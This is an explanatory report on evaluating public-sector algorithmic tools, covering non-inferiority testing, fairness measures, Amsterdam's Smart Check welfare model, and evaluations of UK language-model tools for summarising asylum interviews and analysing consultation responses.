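Suppose the council expects 10% errors on each side and sets a margin of 3 percentage points. It wants at most a 2.5% chance of passing a tool that is really 3 points worse (a one-sided significance level of 2.5%), and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good (80% power). The standard values for these two requirements are 1.96 and 0.84. If the tool and the caseworkers decide separate groups of applications, the number of cases in each group is:

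(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.03² ≈ 1,570

The council would need 3,140 investigated applications in total. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would quadruple that number. Even with the full sample, a tool exactly as good as the caseworkers would fail the test one time in five.

The council can't use statistics to choose the margin. With 20,000 applications a year, a margin of 3 percentage points would allow up to 600 more wrong decisions annually, and the council should be able to say why it would accept them. For example, the savings might pay for faster decisions or a better appeals service. Errors can also build up over time. If the council replaces its tool three times and compares each new tool only with the previous one, the error rate could rise by almost 9 points even though every tool passed its test.

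Careless checking makes this test easier to pass. If investigators reach the wrong answer in a random 10% of cases, a real difference of 3.5 points will be measured as about 2.8, because their mistakes distort the results for both the tool and the caseworkers. A supplier that wants its tool to pass therefore has little reason to complain about poor investigations.

The council can save a lot of work by having the tool and the caseworkers judge the same applications, as long as the caseworkers judge them blind. Only the applications on which they disagree then affect the result, so the number needed depends on how often they disagree. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% of applications, and the council will need about 1,570 in total instead of 3,140. If they disagree on only 7%, as tool A and the caseworkers do, it will need about 610.

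For example, suppose investigators examine the 70 applications on which tool A and the caseworkers disagreed, and find the caseworkers right in 38 and the tool right in 32. The tool made 6 more mistakes in 1,000 applications, a difference of 0.6 points. The confidence interval runs from about 1.0 points better to 2.2 points worse, so tool A passes. If the council had mistakenly analysed the results as if they came from two separate groups, with error rates of around 10%, the interval would have extended to 3.2 points worse and the tool would have failed.

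Tool B, which flags nobody, might also meet the council's standard. It disagrees with the caseworkers only on the 70 applications they flagged. If investigators uphold 40 of those flags and reject 30, tool B has made only 10 more mistakes than the caseworkers, and the upper end of its interval is about 2.6 points, which is low enough to pass. The council therefore needs separate margins for missed cases and wrongly flagged ones.

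### Rare but serious errors

Some errors, such as refusing rent support to a family about to lose its home, are so harmful that an average hardly matters. If a tester reads 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no such error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% under the rule of three (3 divided by 300).

The rule comes from asking how high the tool's rate of serious errors could be and still produce a clean sample, meaning one with no serious errors. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 decisions would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Testers usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less often than that. For a council with 20,000 applications a year, a 1% rate would mean serious errors affecting 200 families. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the tester would need 3,000 decisions with no serious errors.

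If she finds one serious error in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that she would recognise every serious error. If she notices only half of them, the true rate could be as high as about 2% even when she finds none in the 300. She can look for dangerous errors more efficiently by writing difficult test cases, such as an application from someone who has just received an eviction notice. She may learn from these how the tool fails, but not how often it will fail on real applications.

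### Results for separate groups

When the council breaks its results down by group, the error rates are also imprecise for groups with few applications. If the 1,000 applications include 100 from self-employed people and the tool gets 10 of those wrong, its error rate for them could be between about 5% and 18%. To run a non-inferiority test for the self-employed alone, the council would need as many applications from them as the main test needed in total, so it would have to collect more.

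The council should choose the groups before it sees the results. If it checks 20 groups and the tool treats them all alike, there is still about a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference by luck.

The review should also compare error rates between groups instead of kappas. Take a tool that catches 90% of ineligible applicants and wrongly flags 5% of eligible ones in every group. In a group where half of the applicants are ineligible, its kappa against the correct answers is 0.85. In a group where 5% are ineligible, its kappa is 0.61. The kappas differ only because the share of ineligible applicants differs.

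Often the organisation doesn't know which group people belong to. DWP asks Universal Credit claimants optional questions about matters such as ethnicity, but fewer than 70% of the claimants its advances model flagged had given usable answers. Age was therefore the only characteristic protected by equality law that it could measure. It also found that the model was more likely to flag people who were not UK nationals, although staff were equally likely to refuse flagged people whether or not they were UK nationals.

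That mismatch is one reason DWP plans to retrain the model. The model would have passed another common fairness measure, which requires only that flags be equally reliable for each group. Fairness measures can conflict in this way, as Amsterdam found. DWP's two rates also leave out anyone the model didn't flag, so they can't show whether it misses more fraud in one group than in another. A random sample of unflagged requests could show that if it were large enough in each group.

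### Sorting the disagreements

Counts show how often the tool and the caseworkers differ, but someone has to read the files to find out why. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a disagreement can mean that the model is wrong, that the person is wrong, or that the text and the rules allow more than one defensible answer. The council can sort its 70 disagreements with tool A in the same way:

| Finding | Example | What the council does |
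|---|---|---|
| Tool error | The tool treated Ruth's one good month as a steady wage | Corrects the calculation and looks for other files with the same fault |
| Human error | A caseworker overlooked a second bank account | Corrects the decision and checks whether colleagues make the same mistake |
| Open question | The rules don't say whether to average a variable income over three months or twelve | Asks policy staff to settle the rule, then has the cases decided again |

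Adjudication means settling a disagreement through a further, better-informed review. The adjudicator should see both answers without knowing which is the tool's, and should be able to ask for evidence that neither the tool nor the caseworker had. She also needs to be allowed to leave a question open. If she has to choose one answer every time, disagreements caused by vague rules will be counted as mistakes by the tool or the caseworkers.

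Clearer rules can remove some disagreements. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified one vague set of instructions, people agreed more with each other and with the more capable models. The researchers suggest running several models on the same texts and having people read the ones on which the models differ, since people often disagree about those too. That would help a council with thousands of files find its difficult cases without having people read every file. Reviewers should still read some files on which every model agrees, in case the models share a mistake.

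Whether a tool passes can depend on how open questions are counted. The earlier count for tool A, with the caseworkers right in 38 cases and the tool right in 32, assumed that every case had a correct answer. Suppose the adjudicator instead finds 30 tool errors, 24 human errors and 16 open questions. If all 16 count against the tool, it has made 22 more errors than the caseworkers, and its error rate is 2.2 points higher. If all 16 count against the caseworkers, the tool has made 10 fewer errors. With an allowance for chance, the tool clearly fails the 3-point test on the first count and easily passes it on the second. The council should settle its income rule before it decides whether to buy the tool.

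## Amsterdam's test of a welfare screening model

Amsterdam tried many of these checks on Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. The city began designing it in 2019 and stopped it in November 2023. Journalists later examined the model with the city's help, so outsiders know an unusual amount about how the test went.

Under the existing process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. The city found nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to an official's figures reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to do the initial screening instead of caseworkers. It hoped to conduct fewer investigations, have a higher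 share of them be justified, and show less bias than its caseworkers did. It also projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the features, so that staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

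### What the model learned from

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all recipients, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. They could also reflect any caseworker bias, which the model would then learn.

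The gap between half and 7% also changes what a score means. Suppose that half of the training cases were worth investigating, and that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was one of them. Those are odds of 56 to 44, or about 1.27. If only 7% of ordinary applicants are worth investigating, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of even. The same evidence then gives odds of 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096, which is a chance of roughly 9%. To be 56% sure, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that applicants worth investigating look the same in both sets of files, and that the other applicants do too, which may not be true. But it shows how a threshold that seems reasonable in training can flag far too many people afterwards.

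### The pre-pilot

Before the live pilot, the city tested the model retrospectively on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Its analysts ran the model in May 2022, and investigators then re-examined the applications it flagged and gave them new labels. Their findings had no consequences for the applicants.

The new labels had two weaknesses. Investigators received only flagged files, so they knew the model had flagged each one, which could have influenced their judgement. Nobody re-examined the unflagged files, so for those the city still relied on the original caseworkers' view that nothing needed investigating. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged files would have let the city estimate how many cases the model missed.

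The city measured bias by comparing how large a share of each group the model wrongly flagged. It also applied the same measure to its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. This table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, including the later live pilot:

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
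| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found it more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. Although the model was trained on the city's own investigations, its bias ran in the opposite direction to the caseworkers'. This may be because the training cases were so unlike ordinary applications, but the published results aren't enough to confirm it.

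### Reweighting the data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data contain 500 people with a Western nationality, of whom 200 were worth investigating, and 500 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 300 were. A model can then lower its error by picking up on anything that distinguishes the second group, such as a short address history. To remove that incentive, the developers give each case a weight:

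| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 200 cases × 1.25 = 250 | 300 cases × 0.83 = 250 |
| Non-Western | 300 cases × 0.83 = 250 | 200 cases × 1.25 = 250 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is labelled worth investigating, so nationality no longer helps to predict the label. Amsterdam likewise gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases.

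Reweighting changes a case's weight but not its label, so an honest applicant whom a caseworker wrongly marked as suspicious stays marked that way. It also doesn't guarantee any particular result, so the developers have to retrain the model and measure it again. When Amsterdam did this, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

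The city corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Honest full-time parents had already been more likely to be flagged than other honest applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis hadn't included whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a correction for people with a migration background as a whole could leave women in that group worse off. Fewer wrongful flags for the men would improve the group's average even if nothing changed for the women. The results the city gave Lighthouse Reports cover eight characteristics, such as sex, age under 30 and Dutch citizenship, but only one at a time, so they can't show whether women with a migration background ended up worse off.

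### Why the fairness measures disagree

Amsterdam's choice of measure affected what its tests could find. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model on four measures. The figures are rounded here to one decimal place, and the last column is a hypothetical correction.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch if wrongful flags fell to the Dutch level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% | 49.1% |
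| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 27.9% |
| False positive share: share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate: share of people needing no investigation whom the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |

Under the original model, non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, meaning that a larger share of the flags on them were wrong. A city that chose that measure could have concluded from the same results that it needed to protect Dutch applicants.

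The share of each group that was worth investigating, according to the labels, can also be calculated from these figures. Among non-Dutch applicants, those wrongly flagged were 17.7% of the whole group and 43.9% of those who needed no investigation, so about 40% of the group needed no investigation and 60% were worth investigating. The same calculation shows that 47% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating. Both rates are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged in practice, so these figures are a better guide to how the measures relate than to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

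Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It regarded the false discovery rate as a measure of the model's efficiency, not of the harm done to vulnerable groups. But that rate is arguably also a measure of fairness, because if it differs between groups, a flag is more likely to be wrong for one group than for another.

The last column shows what would happen if the city removed enough wrongful flags from non-Dutch applicants to lower their false positive share to 13.7%, while keeping all their correct flags. The gap in the false discovery rate would almost double, from about 6 percentage points to 12. An honest non-Dutch applicant would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an honest Dutch applicant. That chance probably matters more to someone who has filled in the form correctly than the share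 of a whole group that the model wrongly flags.

No adjustment can make all four measures equal, because two of them are linked by a simple equation:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that needs no investigation

Here the last term is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones, so the two groups can't have both equal false positive shares and equal false positive rates unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. To give honest people in both groups the same 26% chance of a flag, the city would have to wrongly flag about 10% of all non-Dutch applicants and 14% of all Dutch ones.

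Reducing bias on one measure does not always increase it on another, although Lighthouse Reports says it does and compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole. In Amsterdam's data, flags on non-Dutch applicants were already wrong less often than flags on Dutch applicants, so removing wrongful flags on non-Dutch applicants widened that gap. If flags on non-Dutch applicants had instead been wrong more often, removing some of the wrongful ones would have narrowed all four gaps at first.

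The conflict also depends on the labels. If caseworkers had been too quick to mark non-Dutch applicants as suspicious, part of the difference between 47% and 60% would reflect their mistakes, and some people counted as correctly flagged would have done nothing wrong. None of the four measures can detect such mistakes, because three rely on the labels being correct and statistical parity doesn't use the labels.

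### The live pilot

In 2023 the city began using the reweighted model on real applications, though sources disagree about the dates. Lighthouse Reports puts the pilot between June and August, while the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August. The tool's official entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July, but it seems to have been written before the pilot ended.

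The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, about a quarter, according to the Dutch law article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), which covers risk profiling. An employee then went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application and decided whether to send the application to an investigator. A different employee made the final decision on the benefit. Applicants learned about the model from the application form and could opt out, but nobody did. Someone who needs welfare may worry that opting out would look suspicious.

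The city introduced the checklist to stop staff from simply confirming the model's suggestions. But one of its questions was whether the three data points that most influenced the model's output clearly indicated an unlawful application. This directed staff to the basis for the model's output before they had formed a view of the case.

According to the journalists, the pilot failed on both main criteria. The number of investigations went up, and investigations were about as likely to find something as before. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of what the pre-pilot had found for the original model.

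The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to Çapkurt, the city found that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, false positives decreased and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Part of this conflict may come from whether people counted needless investigations or calculated their share of the total. When investigations increase, that share can fall slightly while the number of people needlessly investigated rises.

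The evidence of bias against women is also weaker than it looks. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22% difference. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and men and women each made 791 of the applications, a difference of that size would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged, or 14.2% and 11.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 percentage point lower for women to 6 points higher, so chance alone could have produced the gap. The city may have been right to call its analysis inconclusive, but an inconclusive result does not show that the model was fair.

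### No caseworkers to compare with

More applications would have narrowed that interval, but a longer pilot with the same design still would not have shown whom caseworkers would have flagged, because the model had fully replaced their first screening. The city could compare the pilot only with earlier results from the old process, when the applicants may have been different. If more people with complicated finances applied in the summer of 2023, caseworkers might also have ordered more investigations that summer.

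The Pulitzer Center instead says that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Both accounts could be partly true. According to the Algorithm Register, enforcement staff checked the flagged applications, while income-support staff handled the rest and could still refer any of them for investigation. People therefore looked at every application, but the model had already sorted them, so this review couldn't show what caseworkers would have done without the model.

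The comparison mattered because the model in the pilot more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had more often wrongly flagged before. Reweighting may have pushed the model too far the other way, or the mix of applicants may have changed. Staff, whose findings decided which flags counted as wrong, may also have cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily. Having caseworkers review the same applications blind could have helped to separate these explanations. The city could also have randomly assigned half the applications to the model and half to the old process.

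Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged so many people because its threshold was too low, since the share of cases worth investigating was much higher in the training data than in real life. It says the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. But the model would then have missed more of the cases worth investigating, and it might still have been biased.

The journalists' figures also have limits. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce its original split between training and test data. The city's results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall pattern was the same. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it had to trust the city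 but saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### The people on welfare

Welfare clients had opposed the project long before the pilot. In late 2021 the team presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, two months before the analysts ran the model for the pre-pilot, the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that the model infringed fundamental rights and that searching so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

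At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent. Even if the model had flagged every one, roughly 360 of its 408 flags would have been for people who had not committed fraud. The city could reply that the model was also meant to find honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody catches them early.

The team acted on some of the criticism by using fewer variables and removing age, which the council considered discriminatory. Openresearch.amsterdam therefore calls citizen participation "crucial" to the model's development. But the council had asked the city to abandon the model, and the city kept working on it.

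### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, ended the project, and city council members backed his decision the following April. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but the other accounts agree on November 2023.) The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

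Groot Wassink's reason was that the city could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt, vice-chair of a city commission on personal data, objects that nobody can, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. The objection is sound, because the city could not have met the alderman's standard however many applications it tested the model on, and the caseworkers had already failed to meet it. The city could have tested the model against a limit set in advance, such as no more bias than the caseworkers showed.

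Some people see the case as a success for testing. The city tried the model on a limited number of applicants, found that it did not perform well enough and dropped it before it could affect many more. Staff checked every flag before an investigation began, and no application failed because of the score alone. The city stopped even though the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

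Others point out that a flawed model still reached welfare applicants even though Amsterdam had consulted experts, assessed the effect on human rights and tested for bias. De Zwart thinks this shows the limits of such procedures, because the city applied every recommended safeguard to a project he considers a bad idea from the start.

The results suggest that Amsterdam exposed people to the model too early, though they don't settle whether a city should ever profile welfare applicants. A silent trial of the reweighted model on new applications could have shown that it flagged too many people, since that required only counting the flags. With re-investigations like those in the pre-pilot, the trial could also have shown whether the correction for nationality still worked on new applicants. The city needed a live pilot only to learn how staff would use the flags.

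Stopping the model also returned screening to the caseworkers. The city's analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

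## Testing tools that summarise, sort and draft text

Amsterdam's model gave each application a score, and the city could count wrongly flagged applications, even if it couldn't fully trust the labels. Tools built on language models often produce text instead. They summarise a file, sort letters by topic or draft an assessment for an official to approve. Two good summaries of the same file may hardly share a sentence, so testers can't mark a tool by comparing its wording with one correct answer.

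Suppose Ruth's council buys a tool that condenses each application to half a page. Ruth's file has 30 pages, including notes of a phone call in which she explained that March had been an unusually good month. The tool writes that she is self-employed and earned £1,400 in March, and leaves out the phone call. Both statements are true, but a caseworker who reads only the summary will probably overestimate Ruth's income. The caseworker could check a doubtful statement against the file. Discovering the omission would mean reading all 30 pages, which is the work the tool was meant to save, because the summary contains no sign that anything is missing.

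### Grading a summary

To count omissions, an experienced caseworker can read the file before seeing any summary and list the facts that an acceptable summary must contain. Graders then use a rubric, which is a written set of questions with rules for answering them:

| Question | How the grader answers it | Ruth's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain the essential facts? | Ticks them off against the list | Four out of five, because it omits that her income varies |
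| Does the file support every statement? | Traces each statement to a page | Yes |
| Could an error change the decision? | Considers what someone who read only the summary would decide | Yes, so this is a serious error |

The council should report serious errors separately from the average score. The tool's summaries could contain 95% of the essential facts, compared with 92% for caseworkers' summaries, and still be more dangerous if the tool leaves out eviction notices while caseworkers leave out old addresses.

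At least two people should grade each summary separately, since they may disagree about which errors are serious. The council can measure their agreement with kappa. The graders should also grade versions written by people, without knowing who or what wrote each one, as in the MYCIN study.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, some more than 50 pages long. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers received summaries and 15 did not. In the second, the numbers were 45 and 15. The decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with summaries took 23 minutes less to review a transcript, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

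Specialists checked every summary before decision-makers saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation gives no such figure for notes that decision-makers write themselves, so it is unclear whether 9% is better or worse than usual.

Removing the summaries that specialists had rejected also limits what the pilots show about decisions, because the decision-makers never saw them. Quality checkers upheld a similar share of sampled decisions in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected quality, but the groups were small. Even if checkers had reviewed all 429 logged cases and upheld 85% in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 8 percentage points.

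Both groups worked in the same two units, so people in the comparison group might have seen colleagues' summaries. There is no evidence that this happened. However, *i.AI's approach to evaluation* describes people in other trials borrowing colleagues' laptops to use a tool they weren't supposed to have, and suggests assigning whole teams to work with or without the tool.

The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so 23% is about six people.

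The tool came into operational use in April 2026. When an MP asked about error rates that month, the Home Office minister Norris (2026) cited the 9% and 23% from the pilots in *Asylum*. In another answer eight days later, Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. He did not mention specialists screening each summary, although this screening had kept the flawed summaries out of the pilots.

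*AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing for Parliament (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), objects that caseworkers don't have to check summaries against the transcripts. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because someone can read both documents without comparing them. In the pilots, the summaries had no references to the transcript, which made comparison slower. References would help caseworkers find unsupported statements, but they wouldn't reveal omissions. The briefing also objects that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries. Letting them do so would help catch omissions, since applicants know what they said.

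### Sorting consultation responses

When a government consults the public about a policy, officials mainly want to know which concerns come up most often, so misreading one response matters less than misreading an asylum interview. The Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool that lists the themes in a set of responses and marks which ones each response mentions.

The Scottish Government tried Consult, an AI tool for collating consultation responses, on a consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Staff reviewed all 2,000 responses to six questions, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how four officials first edited the tool's list of themes. Six reviewers then divided up the responses. For each one, they saw the tool's themes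 already ticked and corrected any they disagreed with.

The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the tool assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer adds C, precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 0.80. Consult's average F1 was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses.

Makinson and colleagues somewhat overstate the agreement when they say that the tool and the reviewers ranked the themes almost identically. In their example question, the tool found theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, but after corrections the counts were 250 and 329, so B replaced A as the most common theme. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places, though most themes moved much less.

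Consult also rarely identified responses that its incomplete list of themes did not cover. It labelled responses "Other" 47 times, while reviewers did so 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", because they thought the person had given a reason. Reviewers later felt that the tool's original long list had covered most of the missing themes, so editing that list less heavily might have avoided much of the problem.

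The typical review took 23 seconds. That may be enough for a short response, but reviewers can easily accept boxes that are already ticked. For some of the 60%, the reviewer might have chosen different themes if starting from scratch.

Adding a second reviewer doesn't solve this problem if both start from the tool's answers. In a larger test, described in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a DWP consultation about disability benefits. Pairs of reviewers gave identical themes for 65% of responses. In a separate set of responses, a single reviewer left the tool's themes unchanged for 73%. The Incubator concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more closely than reviewers agreed with each other.

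The design could produce that result by itself. Suppose two reviewers each leave 80% of the tool's answers unchanged and their corrections are unrelated. Each agrees with the tool on 80% of answers, but they agree with each other on only about 64%. The tool will therefore look better than a colleague unless the reviewers tend to make the same corrections.

The test also included responses from an organised campaign. Consult's F1 on these responses was only 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, but it was 0.86 in the next round, which had one reviewer per response. The Incubator finds this encouraging, but the score would also have risen if reviewers had been more willing to accept the ticked boxes, even if the tool had not improved.

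### A comparison with independent human answers

Britain's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, tested a similar tool both with and without this influence. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the CAT's output with analyses that people had made independently, covering 11 questions and about 9,100 responses. It also reports live pilots in which people corrected the tool's output:

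| Measure | People worked independently | People corrected the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human themes the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Kappa for assigning themes to responses | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The questions, the people and some of the model versions also differed, so influence may explain only part of the gap. But two of the department's researchers showed a similar pattern when they analysed responses without the tool. Their kappa was 0.77 when they coded 50 responses separately. On two other questions, each checked a tenth of the other's finished work, and the agreement score was 0.99. People may accept a finished analysis that they wouldn't have produced themselves, whether it came from a colleague or a machine.

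Google, whose models the CAT uses, advertises "up to 90% accuracy". In the independent comparison, the tool found 90% of the themes that people had assigned to each response, but people had chosen only 71% of the themes that the tool assigned.

The department describes the CAT's performance as comparable to human experts. Where it could compare them, kappa was 0.56 between the tool and people and 0.52 between people. However, crowd workers recruited online judged 8,498 of those 8,598 responses. On the one question where the department's own researchers worked independently of the tool and each other, kappa was 0.77 between the researchers and 0.60 between the tool and the researchers. That question had only 50 responses, so the result is uncertain, but the evidence that the CAT matches trained crowd workers is stronger than the evidence that it matches experts.

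The department also tested whether the CAT was less accurate for some demographic groups, since a model might misread slang or poor English. It found no evidence of this in three questions answered by about 1,200 people. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* wrongly reports that it found some. The test could still have missed a difference. The participants came from an online panel, and only 11 were aged 70 or over. For people whose main language wasn't English, F1 was about 1 point lower on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the true gap could be about 5 points.

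In live use, officials read a random sample of responses to look for themes the tool has missed. For example, the department recommends reading 120 responses when it expects 15 themes, each mentioned by at least 5% of people. A sample of that size has only a 0.2% chance of missing a particular theme that 5% of people mention, but about a 55% chance of missing a concern raised by one person in 200.

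The department lets officials choose whether to check which themes the tool assigned to each response. That is reasonable if they report only broad findings, such as that many people opposed a change. It would be a poor rule for Ruth's council, where each summary affects somebody's rent.

### Using a second model as the grader

Because grading takes so long, testers increasingly use another language model to do it. The Department for Transport used one to decide whether the CAT's themes matched the human ones. Comparing 12 themes from the tool with 10 from people meant judging 120 pairs for a single question, and the developers wanted to repeat the test whenever they changed the tool. They first checked the grading model against pairs that people had labelled, where its F1 was 0.8. The grader made some mistakes, so the finding that the CAT detected 75% of human themes is approximate.

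A model that grades Ruth's summary needs the whole file to detect omissions. Even then, it may miss the same phone call as the model that wrote the summary. People should therefore check a random sample of the summaries it passes as well as those it fails. They also can't rely on a model's confidence to decide which outputs to check. The department found that the CAT's confidence was almost the same for every classification tested, including ones that reviewers considered wrong.

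In 2025 Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test to decide whether a model can stand in for human graders. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a study of how language models handle questions with false assumptions, applied it with three graduate students. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people grade the same items independently.
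2. The tester sets one person's grades aside, then compares that person and the model with the remaining people on each item.
3. She calculates how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model falls short by less than a fixed allowance, which reflects the savings from using a model. The study used 15 percentage points, the value for skilled graders.
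5. She repeats this for each person. The model passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons, which means two out of three with three people.

Suppose three caseworkers grade 200 summaries, and the model is compared with the first caseworker to see whose grades are closer to the other two's. The model's grade is at least as close as hers on 84% of summaries, and hers is at least as close as the model's on 90%. The model still wins the comparison, despite being 6 points behind, because the data make a shortfall of 15 points or more unlikely. With only 70 summaries, the same percentages would be too uncertain for the model to win. A model can therefore pass even if it grades slightly worse than every person it replaces.

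The result also depends on the people chosen. If all three caseworkers ignore notes of phone calls, a model that ignores them too will pass easily. Passing a test against graduate students also does not show that a model can replace experienced caseworkers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that the test assumes a representative set of items, each graded by several people. It proposes checking instead whether overall agreement stays nearly as high when the model's grades are added to the people's grades.

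Testers can also get a misleading pass by trying many models and prompts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested 5,787 combinations for marking student answers against 103 criteria, or about 56 per criterion. Only 42% passed, but at least one passed for 90 of the criteria. With so many attempts, some may have passed by chance. An organisation that picks the best combination should test it again on new answers.

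### Changing versions and missing examples

A language-model tool may change before its test is finished. When the Department for Transport upgraded the CAT's models, it had to rewrite and retest the prompts. Small changes in the prompts' wording also affected the results. The CAT's average F1 for finding themes in the live pilots was 0.90, but it scored 0.86 in one consultation and 0.95 and 0.98 in two others that used upgraded versions. The department thinks the upgrades probably explain much of the improvement, so the average doesn't show how well the version officials would use next performs.

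The Incubator for AI suggests testing a "frozen snapshot" of a tool while developers keep working on another copy. The council should also record the model version, prompt and settings, and rerun the same set of files after each change. One run isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The transport department averaged the results of its automated theme-finding over five runs.

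Outsiders can't easily tell whether old results still apply. The Home Office's pilots ended in October 2024, 18 months before the asylum tool came into operational use, and Alsherif and Deen report that the department has refused to disclose the tool's prompt. If the department changed the prompt or the model in the meantime, the share of flawed summaries could now be higher or lower than 9%.

An unchanged tool can still receive different material over time. DWP created its list of themes before its consultation closed, so late responses might have raised new concerns. Reviewers therefore checked another 200 responses to each question after the deadline. The F1 score was 0.849, slightly higher than before, although these reviewers also started from the tool's answers.

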